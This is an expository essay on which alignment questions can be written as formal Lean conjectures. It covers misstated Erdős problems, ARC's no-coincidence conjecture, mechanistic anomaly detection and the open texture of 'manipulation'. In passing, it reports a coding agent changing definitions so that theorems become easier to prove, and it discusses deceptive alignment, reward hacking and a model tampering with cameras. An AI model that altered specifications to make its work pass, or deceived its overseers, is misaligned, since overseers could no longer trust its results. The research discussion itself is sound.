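# Kinds of alignment questions that resist statement as formal conjectures

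## What a formal conjecture is and what a theorem prover can settle

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Alignment researchers mostly pose their questions in ordinary language. Mathematicians can state theirs more strictly as formal conjectures, which are unproved statements written in a formal language, with every term defined, so that a machine can check a proposed proof or disproof. Theorem provers, AI systems that search for these proofs and disproofs, can now settle some statements that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. Alignment researchers therefore have a practical reason to ask which of their own questions they could write as formal conjectures, and why the others are hard to state this way.

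An alignment question, in the broad sense, is any question whose answer bears on whether people can rely on an AI system to act as they intend, or on what they should put up with when they cannot. Four examples show the spread:

- Will this assistant manipulate the people who use it?
- Will a model trained in this way hide its aims?
- Can an agent be useful and still accept shutdown?
- How much risk from an AI system is acceptable?

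None of these is a formal conjecture as it stands, and some may never become one.

### The parts of a formal statement

Mathematicians write formal statements in a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof written in its language. The best-known AI results of 2026 use one called Lean. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended, and its use soon spread to mathematical proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

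A statement in Lean has objects, such as numbers or graphs, and definitions that fix what every property of those objects means. It usually also has hypotheses, which restrict the objects, and it has a conclusion to prove. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of such statements called Formal Conjectures. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, reports 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures.

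Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page, the collection's entry in an index of Lean packages, has a very short example. In words: the sum of the numbers e and π is transcendental, which means that it is not a root of any polynomial with rational coefficients (apart from the zero polynomial). In Lean:

```
theorem foo : Transcendental ℚ (rexp 1 + π) := by
  sorry
```

The objects are the two numbers, and `rexp 1` is the exponential function at 1, which is e. `Transcendental` is a definition from Mathlib, the library of definitions and proved theorems that Lean users share. The name `foo` is arbitrary, and `sorry` marks where the proof should go. To settle the conjecture, a prover must replace `sorry` with a proof or prove the negation.

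This example has no hypotheses, because e and π are fixed numbers. Most conjectures cover many objects and need hypotheses. For example, a conjecture by Robin Hartshorne in the same collection concerns vector bundles (a kind of geometric object) on spaces of dimension n. Its Lean form states that the bundle splits into simpler pieces under two hypotheses, that n is at least 7 and that the bundle has rank 2, and dropping either one would produce a different conjecture.

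Some problems ask for a value as well as a proof, such as the smallest n with a certain property. For these, the collection leaves one blank for the value and another for the proof that it is right. Lean can check the proof but not whether the value is a meaningful answer. For example, a solver might enter "the smallest n with that property", which is correct but useless. *Formal Conjectures* leaves that judgment to mathematicians, or to AI systems that can reason about what an answer means.

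### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic one step at a time. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, so a proof that passes them all deserves a lot of trust. The kernel uses only what is in the code, which is the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the proof. The author's intention is not in the code, so the kernel can't check whether the statement matches what the author meant.

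Min, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that no sound automatic method exists for comparing a formal statement with the informal one. One workaround is to have the machine prove the formal statement equivalent to a reference version written by a person. But if the machine may use the whole library, it can prove any two true theorems in the library equivalent, including 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers can bar the checker from using most of the library, but then it misses real matches. Of the matches one such checker reports, 98.0% are correct, but it finds only 48.3% of those that exist. The reference version may also be wrong. Researchers have corrected 118 of the 371 human-written problems in ProofNet, a standard test set, and at least 58 of 672 in another, PutnamBench.

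Software engineers ran into the same difficulty when they began to prove programs correct against written specifications, and they call it the specification gap. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, places the gap between a specification and the computer and physical world it describes, and argues that because of it even formally verified software can contain alarming bugs. For a formal conjecture, the gap is the difference between what the statement literally means and what its author intended.

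One of Paul Erdős's problems shows how small the slip can be. Erdős left hundreds of problems, which supply nearly half the statements in Formal Conjectures. Number 918 is about infinite graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and its chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Infinite sets come in different sizes. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ₀, and the next two sizes up are ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether a graph with ℵ₂ points can need ℵ₂ colours when every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs *at most* ℵ₀.

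The first draft in Lean omitted "or fewer", so it required every part of the graph with ℵ₁ points to need *exactly* ℵ₀ colours. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, found a trivial solution, as *Formal Conjectures* records. Suppose some graph met the draft's condition, and colour any ℵ₁ of its points with ℵ₀ colours. Some colour must cover ℵ₁ points, because ℵ₀ colours covering only ℵ₀ points each would be too few. No lines run between the points of that colour, so they form a part of the graph with ℵ₁ points that needs only one colour, which breaks the condition. No such graph exists, then, but for a reason that has nothing to do with what Erdős and Hajnal wanted to know. The valid proof exposed a one-symbol mistake that did not originate with the formalizer. The 1968 paper has the "at most", but a paper that Erdős published a year later lacks it.

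Sometimes it is hard to tell what a problem's author meant. In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, settled a formal statement of Erdős's problem 124 on its own. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat server (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*), Kevin Buzzard first asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. That version leaves out a key hypothesis, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom works out the most sensible version himself when Erdős's wording is unclear.

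Such errors are common, though most do not make the problem easier. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misstatements. Nearly half misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and another third came from quirks of Lean. For example, one definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. No polynomial satisfied it, because Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient of zero at each power above its degree, and zero is even. In an audit of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and test statements, the maintainers found 14 that did not match their sources. Four of these were impossible to prove as written, seven differed slightly in meaning but were no easier, and three were weaker than intended.

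Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, concludes from this that checking the proof can be left to the machine while a human checks the question. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages but the theorem takes one line, so a person who trusts the kernel to check the proof only has to compare that line with what mathematicians mean by it. That still takes work, and Miranda thinks a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. It also takes someone who understands the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and for problem 124 the Lean experts had to wait for Bloom. Miranda also makes the much broader claim that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle go into such a statement. He sees no principled reason against it, but he gives no worked example.

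A funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, would apply the same division to alignment research. The proposer, a mathematician, wants to formalize existing mathematics of AI safety in Lean, including work by John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy and older results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The proposer would write the definitions and statements by hand, with small test lemmas to catch mistakes, and AI systems would write most of the proofs. A tool called Comparator would then check that the finished file still proves the original statement, because the proposer has seen Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The proposal acknowledges that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. The proposer also thinks the field lacks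 definitions and conjectures more than proofs, though this is disputed.

### What provers had settled by November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had verified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying "both the statement and the proof".

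Those two certifications rest on different work. For the proof, the communities ran Lean's kernel and several independent checkers. For the statement, they confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib already defined it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT established that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether it yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, as HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports. A faulty definition would probably fail that test. It helped most that the definition was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22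 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Valiant's 1979 conjecture is a contrasting case. It holds that no efficient method exists for computing the permanent, which differs from the determinant of a matrix only in its signs. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model and a Lean version that passes the automatic checks. In documentation quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company warns that no human mathematician has checked the proof and that Lean does not establish that the formal statements capture everything the paper claims. Under Miranda's division of the work, the human part remains to be done.

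Other headline results either formalize a known proof or were not formally checked. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which Buzzard discussed the same day in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The proof is formally checked, but it formalizes a known proof from the 1990s. Anthropic repeated this with 1,000 agents in 28.7 hours. For that run, the company supplied the definitions and 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) credits it with autonomous solutions to four open Erdős questions, which AI graders and human experts checked without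 a proof assistant.

Provers have had a run of famous successes, but they do not settle every statement people give them. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures froze a random sample of 100 open statements and solved none in their first attempts, which they ran on a modest budget. By the autumn of 2026 they had reclassified 17 as solved, three of them because somebody had already settled the problem in the literature.

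### Two ways for a question to resist

A question can resist formalization because part of it can't be expressed in terms of objects, definitions, hypotheses and conclusions, so nobody can write a formal statement of it. In other cases people can write formal statements, perhaps many, but none of them captures the question, and a prover might settle them all without answering it.

The second failure is easier to overlook because it produces theorems. It can also be harder to repair than an ordinary misstatement. The draft of problem 918 also missed its question, but changing one symbol fixed it, since the 1968 paper recorded what Erdős and Hajnal had meant. If someone defines "manipulate", proves that an assistant never does it, and then finds that the definition misses an obvious case, there may be no such record to consult, and the next definition may fail on a different case.

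Neither failure has anything to do with how hard a proof is to find. The Riemann Hypothesis has been open for 167 years, and mathematicians have always known exactly what it means. A clearly stated conjecture may even be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation can be proved from them, as *OEIS Open* (2026) notes in describing a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences. The classic example of independence is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither refute nor prove it. Better theorem provers won't change that, even though the hypothesis can be stated in one line.

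The lack of a Lean statement is also weak evidence that a question resists formal statement. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard pointed out that Mathlib could not yet express the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The conjecture equates two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve, and in November 2025 Mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity. Mathematicians have had both definitions on paper for decades, but someone has to write them in Lean, which can be slow. Min and colleagues give the example of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, which took 11 years to formalize, most of them spent on definitions and supporting lemmas.

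A question can be stated as a formal conjecture even if its answer depends on facts that only observation can establish, such as how a particular model behaves after training. An author can write those facts into the statement as premises and prove a conditional theorem of the form "if these premises hold, this conclusion follows". The kernel checks the step from premises to conclusion, but the premises still need evidence from outside mathematics.

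## An alignment question stated as a conjecture, and one still without a statement

A trained neural network predicts its training data well, which almost no network with random weights does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, believes that such a striking regularity must have an explanation in the network's internal structure. If it does, a computer might use the explanation to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has seen it happen. ARC has stated one version of this belief as an exact conjecture, but has not managed to do so for a related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection.

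### From coincidences to circuits

Mathematicians widely believe that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, but they can't prove it. Timothy Gowers explains the belief by saying that nobody sees any reason for the digits to be uneven, and that unevenness without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence. He proposes as a general principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the expansion instead of 10%, there should be an explanation, though perhaps one well short of a proof.

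The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this to neural networks, where the coincidence is that the network makes so few errors on its training data. Some researchers shared ARC's intuition and others did not, but the statement was too informal for either side to argue much about it. ARC wanted an exact version partly to make its belief clear enough to dispute.

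That meant finding exact substitutes for "outrageous" and "reason". For "outrageous", Jacob Hilton of ARC hopes to rely on the complexity of a statement rather than on mathematical taste. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of coming true, about ten of them will, and those ten need no explanation. A coincidence needs a reason only when it is too unlikely to be accounted for by counting possibilities in this way.

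ARC's conjecture concerns reversible circuits. A circuit passes a string of bits through layers of simple gates, and it is reversible if no gate sends two different inputs to the same output. A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore shuffles the 2^(3n) possible strings. ARC suggests drawing one at random by using n² layers of n gates, with random wiring between layers. Each gate maps three bits to three bits by a rule picked at random from the 40,320 reversible ones.

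A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. To see how surprising this is, treat C as a perfectly random shuffle. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n bits left to vary, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. Each has a chance of 2^(−n) of producing an output that ends in n zeros. One should therefore expect 2^(2n) × 2^(−n) = 2^n hits, and the chance of no hits at all is about

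(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, that means about a million inputs and about a thousand expected hits. The chance of no hits is less than one in 10^444.

Some circuits still have P. The simplest flips every bit, so an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. Real circuits are not perfectly random shuffles, and P is much more common among them than the calculation suggests. Even so, the calculation suggests that a circuit with P has some special structure, as the bit-flipping circuit does.

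The "reason" becomes a string of bits called the advice, which an algorithm V, the verifier, reads along with the circuit. The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) such that:

- for every reversible circuit C with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V outputs 1
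- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

The conjecture requires a single algorithm V that works for every circuit C. If people could choose V after seeing C, they could build the right answer into it and the conjecture would be trivial. An algorithm that always outputs 1 meets only the first condition, and one that never outputs 1 meets only the second. Trying all 2^(2n) inputs would give the right answer but take far too long.

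The advice does not have to prove that C has P. Take a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only the middle n bits affect whether an input violates P, which leaves 2^n cases, each with a 2^(−n) chance of a violation. The circuit therefore has P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. When it does, the only explanation may be that the first n bits stay unchanged. V must then accept that explanation as advice, and will also accept it for similar circuits that lack P. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are rare among random ones.

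### Why ARC chose this wording

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 after several versions that did not work. In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its researchers explain that the earliest version was about graphs. The coincidence in that version was a graph with far more triangles than a random graph should have. They found a proof, but it worked for a fairly uninteresting reason, and they concluded that the setting was too simple.

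ARC next considered ordinary circuits with one output bit, where the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But deep random circuits of this kind mostly give the same output whatever the input, so always outputting 1 is not surprising. V could also check for this without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. ARC then tried circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. A few random runs are not enough to check this property, since an all-zero output may be too rare to turn up, but the random circuits still behaved nothing like random functions. Random reversible circuits do seem to behave like random shuffles, though this is only conjectured.

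ARC found these misstatements by thinking, without a theorem prover, and could tell they were wrong because the informal claim was its own. It expects there may be more. If somebody finds a trick that makes the current version trivial, ARC will reword it.

The 99% figure was chosen for convenience, but 100% would change the question. One input that gives a hit is enough to show that a circuit lacks P. If V could never accept a circuit that lacks P, every circuit with P would need a certificate that is just as easy to check. That version of the conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP, which says that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short proofs, the "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think this is false. With 99%, V only has to detect that something about a circuit is not random. For example, it could accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates without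 checking whether the circuit has P.

The link to NP = coNP rests on a construction in ARC's post. Given any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, one can build a reversible circuit on 3n bits that leaves its input unchanged if D outputs 1 on the first n bits, and otherwise flips the last n. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when D outputs 1, so the new circuit has P if and only if D never outputs 1. The post mistakenly gives the opposite condition, that D is satisfiable (outputs 1 for some input). Lean would not have accepted this error, but it doesn't harm the argument.

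### What a proof or a refutation would show

Theorem provers may never settle the conjecture. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory, like the continuum hypothesis. A proof would have to rule out any circuit that has P by pure chance, and ARC expects that no proof can do this, even though nobody would believe such a circuit exists.

A refutation would be very hard too. If NP equalled coNP, a suitable V would exist and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which implies P ≠ NP (here P is a class of problems, not the property of circuits), one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a response to ARC, makes this point, and its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false. According to ARC, many theoretical computer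 scientists do too. The response also shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% could be raised arbitrarily close to the maximum, though the verifier would be slower. An ARC researcher replied that the stronger version seemed plausible too.

A proof would cover one property of one kind of circuit, not neural networks, and it would show that good advice exists without showing how to find it. The advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense, because the conjecture only requires that V give the correct output when it receives the advice. A refutation would mean that every candidate V fails on some circuits, but those circuits might look nothing like a trained network. ARC says a refutation could still make it lose faith in its research direction, unless the problem was in the conjecture's wording. The conjecture is therefore a fairly indirect test of the intuition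 behind ARC's work.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts the intuition. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists his critique alongside ARC's own posts. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain square tables of 1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason and found none. They are therefore committed to saying that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation everyone has missed.

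### A statement with one undefined word

The Alignment Research Center has not worked directly on the no-coincidence conjecture for some time. Its newer goal is to estimate what a network does more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18, and estimating it from random runs would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each chance separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

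The matching sampling principle says that an estimator with a good explanation of the network can always do at least as well as sampling. The network has weights θ and takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. For every architecture there is an estimator G such that, for every choice of weights, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, for which the following holds at every error tolerance ε:

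- G takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than the expected error of that sample: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]
- G is mechanistic.

The contexts close a loophole in ARC's first draft, where G had to estimate only the network's average output, and the explanation could simply contain that number. With a random context, G has to answer a question that was not known when the explanation was written.

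The only inexact word in the statement is "mechanistic", and the principle depends on it. Without that condition, G could match sampling simply by sampling. ARC uses examples to explain the word. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but G runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic G should estimate 100/2^n, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

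In June 2026, Mike Winer tried to state this as a rule in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, writing that one must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, either in the whole model or in any part of it. He warns that readers will still not fully understand the concept. The boundary between mechanistic methods and others has also become clearer over time. *Competing with sampling* suggested, as a rough guide, that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling. Winer allows a method to choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions from them about the cases it has not examined.

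Researchers can make progress without the definition because they can agree on whether a particular algorithm is mechanistic. ARC has algorithms that compete with sampling for several problems with random inputs. One estimates how much of a sphere lies on the right side of many random planes at once, and another estimates the average output of a network with random weights. The results for networks with learned structure are much more limited. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

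A theorem prover could not make the same judgment. If ARC gave it the principle without the third condition, it would presumably return a proof that uses sampling, much as AlphaProof returned a trivial solution to the misworded Erdős problem. To use a prover on the full principle, ARC needs a definition of "mechanistic" that also excludes disguised sampling.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The idea that still has no formal statement began with an example about a diamond in a vault. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts that they will show the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The owner wants to tell these cases apart, but the predicted pictures are the same in both.

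ARC hopes to find out why the model makes the predictions it does in normal cases, and then to check whether a new prediction arises for the same reason. If it doesn't, the detector raises an alarm. Winer says that success would solve deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only to avoid correction, and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. But he also says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to explain how the method would work, and that he doubts anyone else at ARC can. The idea is mostly on hold.

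*MAD Agenda*, a research plan from outside ARC, does propose concrete mathematical conjectures on the subject. It does not clearly contradict Winer, because it presents them as steps whose proof or refutation would be progress towards a solution, and its author is still working on defining the problems. Experiments are possible without a general definition of an anomaly, because experimenters can build models whose anomalies they know in advance and score a detector against those. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detectors did well on some tasks, but none did well across all the models and tasks they tried.

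A conjecture would need a general definition of when two predictions have the same reason, and the no-coincidence conjecture does not supply one. In that conjecture, a reason is any string that makes V output 1, which is enough to ask whether a reason exists but not whether two predictions share it. No two inputs pass through a network in exactly the same way. A new lamp in the vault changes the computation a little, and so does a photograph taped over the camera lens. The definition has to say that the reason stays the same with the lamp but changes with the photograph, and nobody has worked out how to do that.

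Several of Matolcsi's objections concern what an explanation should contain. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model can explain this further. Any explanation must therefore leave some facts unexplained. But an explanation is useless for safety if one of those facts can be that the model behaves nicely whenever somebody asks it to. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

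He also worried that the search for the best explanation would take too much computation. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity accounts for both. The search might use up its available computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deceptive part of the model.

Matolcsi's objection about goals applies most directly to the vault. People often explain events by saying that somebody competent wanted them to happen. For example, they expect food on the shelves because the shop has competent staff. If the pictures are explained by a capable AI system wanting the cameras to show a diamond, that explanation is equally true whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi did not know to what extent ARC could allow explanations of this kind.

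In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC answered that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern outside data. It no longer has to decide which questions deserve the explanation's limited space. One explanation, about as long as the model, should help with typical questions about it, and the estimator can work out unstructured details by computing for longer. The researcher used simplicity to separate facts that can be accepted from those that need explaining. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a very simple fact, while the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it without breaking it down.

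These answers make ARC's plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational problem by calling the behaviour a brute fact. They help much less with anomaly detection, since they specify what an explanation should cover but not when two explanations are the same. Matolcsi replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to continue the argument. He had estimated the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about zero, and said his former colleagues usually estimated 10 to 20%.

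### Whether stating or proving is the bottleneck

In January 2025, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* urged alignment theorists to prepare for AI systems that could write near-superhuman proofs in Lean, which its author expected within months. It recommended that each researcher have a list of 100 to 1,000 formal questions ready, so that nobody would waste a week thinking of what to ask. When a reader asked to see the list so far, the author replied that it did not exist because the language for asking the questions did not exist. Lean users had not yet formalized most of the concepts the author wanted to ask about, such as computational complexity and Nash equilibria (situations in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). The author, then an undergraduate, began writing the definitions but found the project too big for one person. Min and colleagues argue that this is normal,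 since a theorem usually needs a web of definitions and lemmas before anyone can state it.

The provers took more than a few months to arrive. They have also found counterexamples, including one that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In 2026 an advocate of "theory uplift", the use of such systems to speed up alignment theory, predicted that by early 2027 an AI system would be able to answer almost any well-specified mathematical question more efficiently than nearly all experts. The advocate expected the main shortages then to be tools for writing specifications and institutions able to spend large sums on the work, and thought almost nobody was building anything that could turn $100 million of computing credits into mathematics useful for safety.

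Kaarel Hänni, an alignment researcher, replied that the more basic shortage is of precise mathematical problems worth solving. He thinks that turning almost any scientific or philosophical problem into well-defined mathematics is most of the work of solving it, and that nobody knows how to do this systematically. He pointed out that there are very few precise mathematical problems whose solutions would excite economists or physicists. As far as he knows, there are almost none whose solutions would help much with advanced AI, although a single good one would be enough. Another commenter said that alignment needs better concepts more than it needs guarantees.

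The advocate mostly accepted this but thought that making proofs easier to produce would help people find the concepts. A theorist who proposes a definition could learn within hours what follows from it, discard it if the consequences are absurd, and try another. The gain would depend on the subject. The advocate thought that the question of how to break a neural network into meaningful circuits was close to having an exact statement, and that the question of whether different moral views would converge was very far from having one.

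ARC's history partly supports each side. ARC learned from the proof about triangles that its setting was too simple, and a prover might have found the trick with random runs in an afternoon. But somebody had to think of reversible circuits, and a prover that only answers questions would not have suggested them. Mechanistic anomaly detection does not yet have a definition to test. So provers help most once somebody has a first draft of a statement, and on this evidence Hänni is right that the first draft is scarcer.

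A third view is that the aim is clear thinking rather than a formal statement. In 2021 the alignment researcher adamShimi wrote in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization", by which he means being able to think about a subject without muddle. He argues that informal work often achieves this, and that formal work can hinder it by looking much more serious than the fuzzy idea behind it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the best formal work is deconfusion, citing Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. Shimi agreed about Pearl's work but noted that later work had questioned some of its assumptions, so even a very successful formalization may not be final.

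The two positions are closer than they sound. ARC wrote its conjecture partly to explain more concretely what it already believed, which is a kind of deconfusion. But a conjecture can also be settled without much deconfusion. The Jacobian counterexample settled its question, but the mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that it mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials".

### "Not yet" and "never"

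Nobody has stated mechanistic anomaly detection as a conjecture, but that doesn't show it can't be done. The no-coincidence principle had no exact version before 2023 either. Supporting the claim that a question can never be stated as a conjecture requires an argument that covers every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of. A list of failed attempts is not enough, because one acceptable statement would refute the claim.

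The argument would also have to say what counts as acceptable. Brun's *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan’s Argument* discusses three kinds of test that philosophers of logic apply. A formal version of a sentence should be true in the same circumstances as the original, its form should correspond to the original's wording, and it should fit the way one formalizes similar sentences. Anyone who says "never" should be able to name such a test that every candidate must fail, and explain why. Otherwise, "never" may only mean that no candidate would satisfy the speaker.

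Agreement about particular cases before anyone has a definition suggests that a question could eventually be stated formally, because people who understand the question can then recognise a wrong definition. Stronger evidence is that the failed attempts fail for reasons that somebody can name and the next attempt removes. ARC's versions of the no-coincidence conjecture followed this pattern. The matching sampling principle partly fits, since one loophole has been closed, several special cases have been solved, and people mostly agree about which algorithms are mechanistic.

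For mechanistic anomaly detection, people agree on particular cases but have no serious candidate for a definition of the whole idea. Everybody can tell a guarded diamond from a photograph taped over a camera lens, which suggests that there is a real distinction to define. Even a bad candidate would help, because people could learn what to fix from how it failed. Nobody has argued that the idea can never be formalized, so "not yet" is a fair description, but there is less reason to expect a formal statement here than for the matching sampling principle.

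## Open-textured concepts: the case of manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define than the difference between a guarded diamond and a photograph taped over a camera lens, where people can at least recognise a bad definition. Most people would agree that an assistant manipulates a customer if it lies to her to sell her something, but they disagree about flattery and about a video feed that keeps somebody up until three in the morning. For some AI systems there may be no answer yet, because nobody has had to decide how the word applies to anything like them.

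### Words with undecided cases

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this kind of gap in 1945. He called it *Porosität* in German, and William Kneale suggested the English name, open texture, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate, such as "is a cat", as having open texture if there could be an object for which people's past use of the word and the facts about the object leave open whether the predicate applies.

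Waismann imagines a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People learned the word "cat" from animals that do neither, so their use of it doesn't settle whether this one is an extraordinary cat or a new species. Waismann presents the case partly as a puzzle about knowledge, and Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises him for blurring that puzzle with the one about the word's use. But somebody could know everything about the animal and still be unable to say whether it is a cat.

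A stricter definition does not permanently rule out unclear cases. Waismann imagines chemists who define gold by its spectrum and then find a substance that passes every test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Some philosophers reply that "gold" names a natural kind, whose boundaries science will eventually discover. Even if they are right, this does not help much with manipulation, since nobody expects laboratory experiments to discover its boundaries.

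H. L. A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but its drafters never thought about electric toy cars. Hart held that the word "vehicle" does not settle the case, so an official must choose, guided by the rule's purpose.

Several other defects look similar:

- "Tall" is vague. Heights shade into one another, and people can repair the word by agreeing on a number, such as 1.835 metres. They know in advance where the trouble lies, which they don't with "cat".
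- "Bank" is ambiguous. It has two meanings, and a speaker only has to say which one she intends.
- "Democracy" is essentially contested, in a phrase W. B. Gallie coined in 1956. People who agree on every fact about a country may still dispute whether it is a democracy, because each side is defending a view of what makes democracy valuable.

"Manipulation" has all of these defects to some degree. It is vague about how much pressure is too much. It is ambiguous because machine-learning researchers also use "strategic manipulation" for people gaming an automated system. It is also contested, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows with organ donation. Registering everyone as a donor unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors, mainly through inertia. Some people see this as a beneficial manipulation, while others argue that it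 still does harm because it overrides people's autonomy.

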